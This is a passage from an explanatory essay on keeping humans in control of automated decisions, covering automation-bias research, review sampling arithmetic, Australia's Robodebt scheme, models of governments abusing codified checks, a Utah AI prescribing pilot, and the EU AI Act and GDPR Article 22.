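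Selection can also hide cases where oversight prevented automation. If a rule stops a company from using a machine, there may be no product, lawsuit or layoff to study. The duty to give reasons discouraged some lenders from using neural networks, but the models they never built are hard to count. The famous cases may therefore exaggerate how often mandates encourage automation.

Researchers could choose the federal rule on electronic insurance requests as a case before anyone knows its outcome. The rule covers Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of plan, but not employer plans. Researchers could measure how many requests each group decides without a person, both now and after the 2027 deadline. The comparison would be imperfect because the same insurer often runs both kinds of plan and may install one system for all of them. If automation rose equally in both groups, the rule might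 have had no effect, or its effects might have spread to employer plans. Studying insurers that run only employer plans could partly separate these possibilities.

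## Keeping people in control of processes that are easy to automate

When software takes over decisions that affect people's money, health or rights, legislators often require a person to review those decisions. Review gives people meaningful control only if reviewers have the time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome, and sometimes do change it. The Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches had the authority, but they reportedly had 1.2 seconds per claim, a figure Cigna disputes.

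### How well people review machines

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten policies on risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green compared what these policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. Green also thinks a useless review can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

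Some people accept software's advice too readily, which is called automation bias, while others reject good advice because it came from a machine. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that researchers still debate how strong these biases are. Laux also cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more after hearing that a human was involved, but that trust is misplaced if the human has little influence.

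Newer experiments mostly support Green. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but were sometimes deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from just over 80 percent to under 50.

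*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when the person was better and to hurt when the AI was better. As models improve, a reviewer who is free to change any answer may therefore lower average accuracy. But there are other reasons to have a reviewer, who might prevent a rare disaster or listen to someone whose case is unusual.

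In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein argues that this kind of research can't show what human oversight achieves. The experiments are highly stylized, and researchers treat oversight as one thing, although the law uses people in at least three ways: as the final decision-maker, as the operator of a system, or as an input in a supply chain. Each role gives the person a different relationship to the organization that controls the machine.

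The criticism fits the mammogram experiment, in which no patient's treatment depended on the answers and no manager was tracking how long the radiologists took. Radiologists in a hospital might do better or worse. But this uncertainty doesn't help legislators who rely on human review, because it means the studies can't establish whether such review works in real organizations. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its own reviewers are effective before it may use the algorithm.

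### One reviewer and a thousand decisions

Suppose the baker's bank now lets software decide 1,000 loan applications a day and employs one person to review them. In a working day of 7.5 hours, the reviewer has 27 seconds for each. That is enough time to confirm that the baker's late payments are in the file, but not to find out that her husband was ill that year. If 20 of the decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches 30 percent of the errors, 14 remain.

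The reviewer could instead pick 50 decisions at random and spend nine minutes on each. On average, only one of those 50 would be wrong.

| | Quick look at all 1,000 | Close reading of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 27 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Wrong decisions the reviewer sees | 20 | About 1 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 6 | About 1 |
| Wrong decisions left | 14 | About 19 |
| What the bank learns about the error rate | It is at least 0.6% | A rough figure that improves with each day's sample |

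The quick look helps more applicants that day. But a reviewer who has corrected six decisions can't tell whether the software made 20 errors or 100. A manager who sees six corrections in 1,000 decisions may conclude that the software is almost always right.

A single day's sample gives only a rough estimate, since one error in 50 cases is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to more than 10 percent. After 20 working days, the reviewer has read 1,000 cases closely. If 20 of them were wrong, the true rate is probably between about 1.2 and 3.1 percent, assuming a close reading finds nearly all the errors. The bank also has 20 properly examined errors. If half of them come from the same fault, fixing it prevents about ten wrong decisions a day, more than the quick look caught.

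Sampling also copes better with growth. As machines produce more decisions than people can verify, reviewers have less time for each one, but the sample needed to estimate an error rate hardly grows. However, sampling leaves most individual mistakes in place until the bank finds and fixes their cause. Random samples are also poor at finding rare, serious errors, so the bank might sample refusals and large loans more heavily. It could also measure how well the quick look works by including a few decisions it knows to be wrong.

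Laux distinguishes overseers who can shape a decision before it takes effect from those who can only correct it later. Either kind may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. The bank might reward the quick reviewer for clearing cases, or ask the manager who bought the software to interpret the samples.

### Robodebt

Good records don't help if nobody with power acts on them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, reclaimed supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. When the two sets of records didn't match and the person didn't produce old payslips or other evidence, the government spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

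Suppose a baker's assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the rules, she gets A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| While she was on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
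| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$550 | A$550 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but an auditor who repeated the calculation would still get A$5,850, because the arithmetic is right. The mistake was treating an average as proof of what she earned in a particular fortnight, which the law didn't allow.

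Before the scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. At its height, the system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and people had to prove, sometimes years later, that they didn't owe the money.

Government lawyers warned from the start, in 2014, that averaging didn't fit the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard individual appeals ruled against debts based on averages. The government neither appealed those rulings nor applied them to everyone else, and because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, outsiders couldn't easily see the pattern. In 2018 a law firm also concluded in draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials left the advice as a draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

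By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides. It also found that officials had misled both the Cabinet and the ombudsman who investigated the scheme. Its 57 recommendations included that the government open the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts and consider giving a body the power to audit such decisions.

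An ordinary reviewer would probably not have stopped Robodebt. A reviewer checking each debt against the procedure would have approved the assistant's A$5,850 debt. To stop the scheme, the reviewer would have needed the authority to challenge the averaging rule, which is hard to do when reviewing one file at a time.

Green proposes oversight at that higher level. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written justification of why the algorithm suits the decision and win approval through a democratic review. This would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. Officials might also write a misleading justification, as they misled the Cabinet about Robodebt. But in that case, publication would at least have let outside lawyers object to the averaging before the first letter went out.

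Laux extends the distrust to the overseers and, drawing on democratic theory, suggests six principles for their work: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. Collective decisions take more staff time than some of the others. If two people at the baker's bank had to check every loan within the same total staff time, each would have 13.5 seconds per loan.

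### When the next government inherits the procedure

Robodebt's designers wanted to save money. Peterson instead asks whether procedures built for good oversight would hinder a government that sets out to misuse its powers. In the model, a well-meaning government first decides how widely to use AI and how far to codify the checks on it. A new government then takes over the whole system. Some things it might do are clearly legal, some are clearly illegal, and many are arguable.

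The new government can break the law openly and hope to get away with it, or it can look for an arguably legal action that passes review, revising its proposal after each rejection. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of passing and lasting long enough to do damage, the chance of at least one success is 18 percent with ten separate attempts and 87 percent with 100.

Codification makes this search easier. When hundreds of officials judge cases for themselves, one may reject a proposal that another approved, and any of them might talk to a journalist or refuse to cooperate. A standard check gives the same result every time, so what the government learns in one office applies in the others.

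These invented figures illustrate the result. They assume that a government with bad intentions has already taken office.

| | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that quiet abuse succeeds | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little codification | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| Moderate codification | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Heavy codification | 15% | 40% | 49% |
| Good records, little standardization | 15% | 5% | 19% |

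The first round of codification makes open abuse much harder, so the total risk falls. The next round deters little additional open abuse but makes the search even easier, so the risk rises again. In the model, improving auditability without adding standardization does not raise the risk in this way.

That last result is partly built into the model, because Peterson assumes that auditability makes open abuse harder but doesn't help with the search. In practice, an official who can read the auditors' files may learn what auditors overlook. Peterson also accepts that clear rules can shrink the range of arguable actions, and if they shrink it fast enough, more codification may not be dangerous at all. Nobody has yet tested the model on real governments. One prediction is that after a change of government, agencies with more automated and standardized review should push through more contested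 but procedurally correct actions.

Peterson advises keeping the records but limiting how many proposals political leaders can run through the system, separating the people who evaluate proposals from those who carry them out, and making abuses quick to reverse. A later government that wants to undo heavy codification will probably manage only part of it, because rebuilding a large system is expensive.

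Caputo (2026) is more hopeful about what AI could do for oversight in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Caputo calls a government "scrutable" if outsiders can understand its actions and tell who is responsible for them. American law has tried to achieve this by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons, and these requirements have grown over time. The government recently took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard, handling 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction in the process. Courts often check only that the agency followed the required steps, because they can't judge the science.

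AI could let courts, legislators and the public question an agency's evidence and assumptions directly, at much lower cost. At the extreme, an overseer could examine every decision instead of a sample. Caputo also wants agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system and to go through a new legal process when an update effectively changes the rule the system applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Since one audit can cover many decisions, agencies could need less procedure overall.

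Suppose a second AI system at the baker's bank reads all 1,000 decisions, flags 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and mistakenly flags 3 percent of the right ones. The reviewer then has about 45 cases to read and ten minutes for each. This combines the coverage of the quick look with nearly the depth of the sample. But both systems may be prone to the four errors that the second system misses, so the bank would still need to sample some unflagged cases.

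Cheaper checking would have helped the victims of Robodebt less, since lawyers and tribunal members had already found the problem. Caputo and Peterson also disagree, in effect, about reusing checks. Caputo's approach saves money by applying one audit to many decisions, while Peterson fears a government that learns to pass one check and then passes it wherever it is used. An overseer could reduce that danger by running its own checks, varying them and keeping some secret.

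That overseer's place in government matters. In June 2026, as Caputo describes, the US Supreme Court ended the arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Office of Government Integrity that would detect and disclose misuse of government data and technology. If a president could dismiss its head at will, the office would be weakest against the kind of government Peterson worries about.

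Caputo's proposal could also make oversight less dependent on standard forms. If an overseer's software can interpret ordinary prose, the bank's officers can explain each loan in their own words and outsiders can still compare the cases. But the bank could use similar software to automate the officers' job by learning from the same explanations.

### Keeping control in practice

An institution can send detailed records only to its overseers, as American stock brokers did with their order audit trail. This follows Peterson's advice to separate evaluation from operations, but the institution can still use its own files to automate its work. It may also lose the kind of error data that Social Security used to train its judges. Secrecy can also protect the institution from criticism, as the unpublished tribunal decisions did in Robodebt. People need to see the reasons for decisions about them,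 so only the overseers' tests and the most detailed logs are good candidates for secrecy.

Employees are more likely to override software if doing so can't hurt their careers. American bank regulators, worried about discrimination, instead discouraged overrides by warning lenders about them. A law could protect officials who record an honest reason for departing from the software, while auditors check whether those officials treat similar people alike. Auditors should also look at cases where an official wrongly followed the software, because otherwise following it will always be the safer choice for the official. A target for the number of overrides would be a mistake, because staff would change decisions just to meet it.

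Appeals let someone reconsider an unusual case, and they cost the institution little, mostly because few people appeal. If one in ten of the people affected by the bank's 20 wrong decisions a day appeals and 80 percent of them win, appeals correct fewer than two of those decisions. The person who hears an appeal needs the authority to make an exception, and someone also needs the authority to change the rule. An agency could be required to look for similar cases whenever it loses an appeal. That would be expensive after a ruling against something like income averaging, but it would help people who never complained.

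An institution that has dismissed everyone who can do the work may be unable to turn off a bad system. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI research lab of the Spanish bank Santander, proposes a scoring method that accounts for this. If automating a job would save enough, the method scores the risks of losing unwritten knowledge, becoming less resilient, having to bring people back because of regulation, and losing public trust. In the paper's example of a British loan-approval job, the regulatory score is 0.85, above the limit of 0.70, so the software does the work and a person supervises. The researchers set the weights by their own judgment and tried the method only on simplified job profiles.

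Their method also gives a warning when software takes over work that accounts for at least 80 percent of a process's time, unless regulation requires a person somewhere in the process. This exception seems too generous, because a required reviewer with 27 seconds per loan would be enough to prevent the warning but couldn't take over if the software failed.

The baker's bank could keep its officers in practice by sending them 20 of the 1,000 daily applications at random and hiding the software's answers. At 45 minutes each, these would take 15 hours a day, or the work of two full-time employees. The bank would then have a small team that can still judge loans, and it could compare the team's independent decisions with the software's. But if the system went down, the team could handle only 2 percent of the usual volume, so the bank would also need a plan for which applicants could wait.

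Staged release concentrates human review on the period when people know least about a system. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

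This uses far less of physicians' time than permanent review would, and the short list limits the harm from a mistake. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare problems. If the AI makes a serious error with one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61 percent chance that it will make none with the first 500. A physician may also miss an error. Regulators who copy the design should make each stage depend on results as well as the number of patients. They should also bring back full review after a major update, because 500 good prescriptions from an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Caputo's rule for changed systems would serve a similar purpose.

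### The European rules

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and parts of education, medicine and public administration.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces Article 14 of the EU AI Act in full. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for their own automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. For some systems that identify people by their bodies or faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for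 a review or require that anyone be able to do the work by hand after the system is stopped.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment published on July 24, 2026 postponed the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The deadlines were postponed partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

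A summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, presents the amendment as mainly a change of deadlines that keeps the Act's basic approach. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, agrees that little has changed and complains that the EU only gave itself more time.

Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight is effective. Langer and colleagues explain that a checklist is cheap. It might cover whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. But the reviewer at the baker's bank could satisfy every item and still miss 14 of 20 errors. An experiment could measure how many bad decisions reviewers notice, but it requires specialists, and an institution may have to repeat it when the software or staff change.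 Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and small businesses without compliance departments may be too unsure of the rules to use AI.

European data-protection law already restricts automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with exceptions for consent, some contracts and decisions that a law authorizes. Laux describes the weakness of the word "solely". If a university's software ranks applicants and an employee makes the final choice, Article 22 may not apply, even if the employee always follows the ranking. Data-protection regulators have responded that token human involvement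 doesn't count.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. So a bank can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign whatever the score implies. But stricter rules also make it more expensive to automate simple, harmless decisions, and they may lead institutions to hire more people mainly to sign off on decisions.

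Article 22 may still change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the rewrite, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed this because it regards Article 22 as a key safeguard. The Council agreed its position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and now has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 remains in force until they agree.
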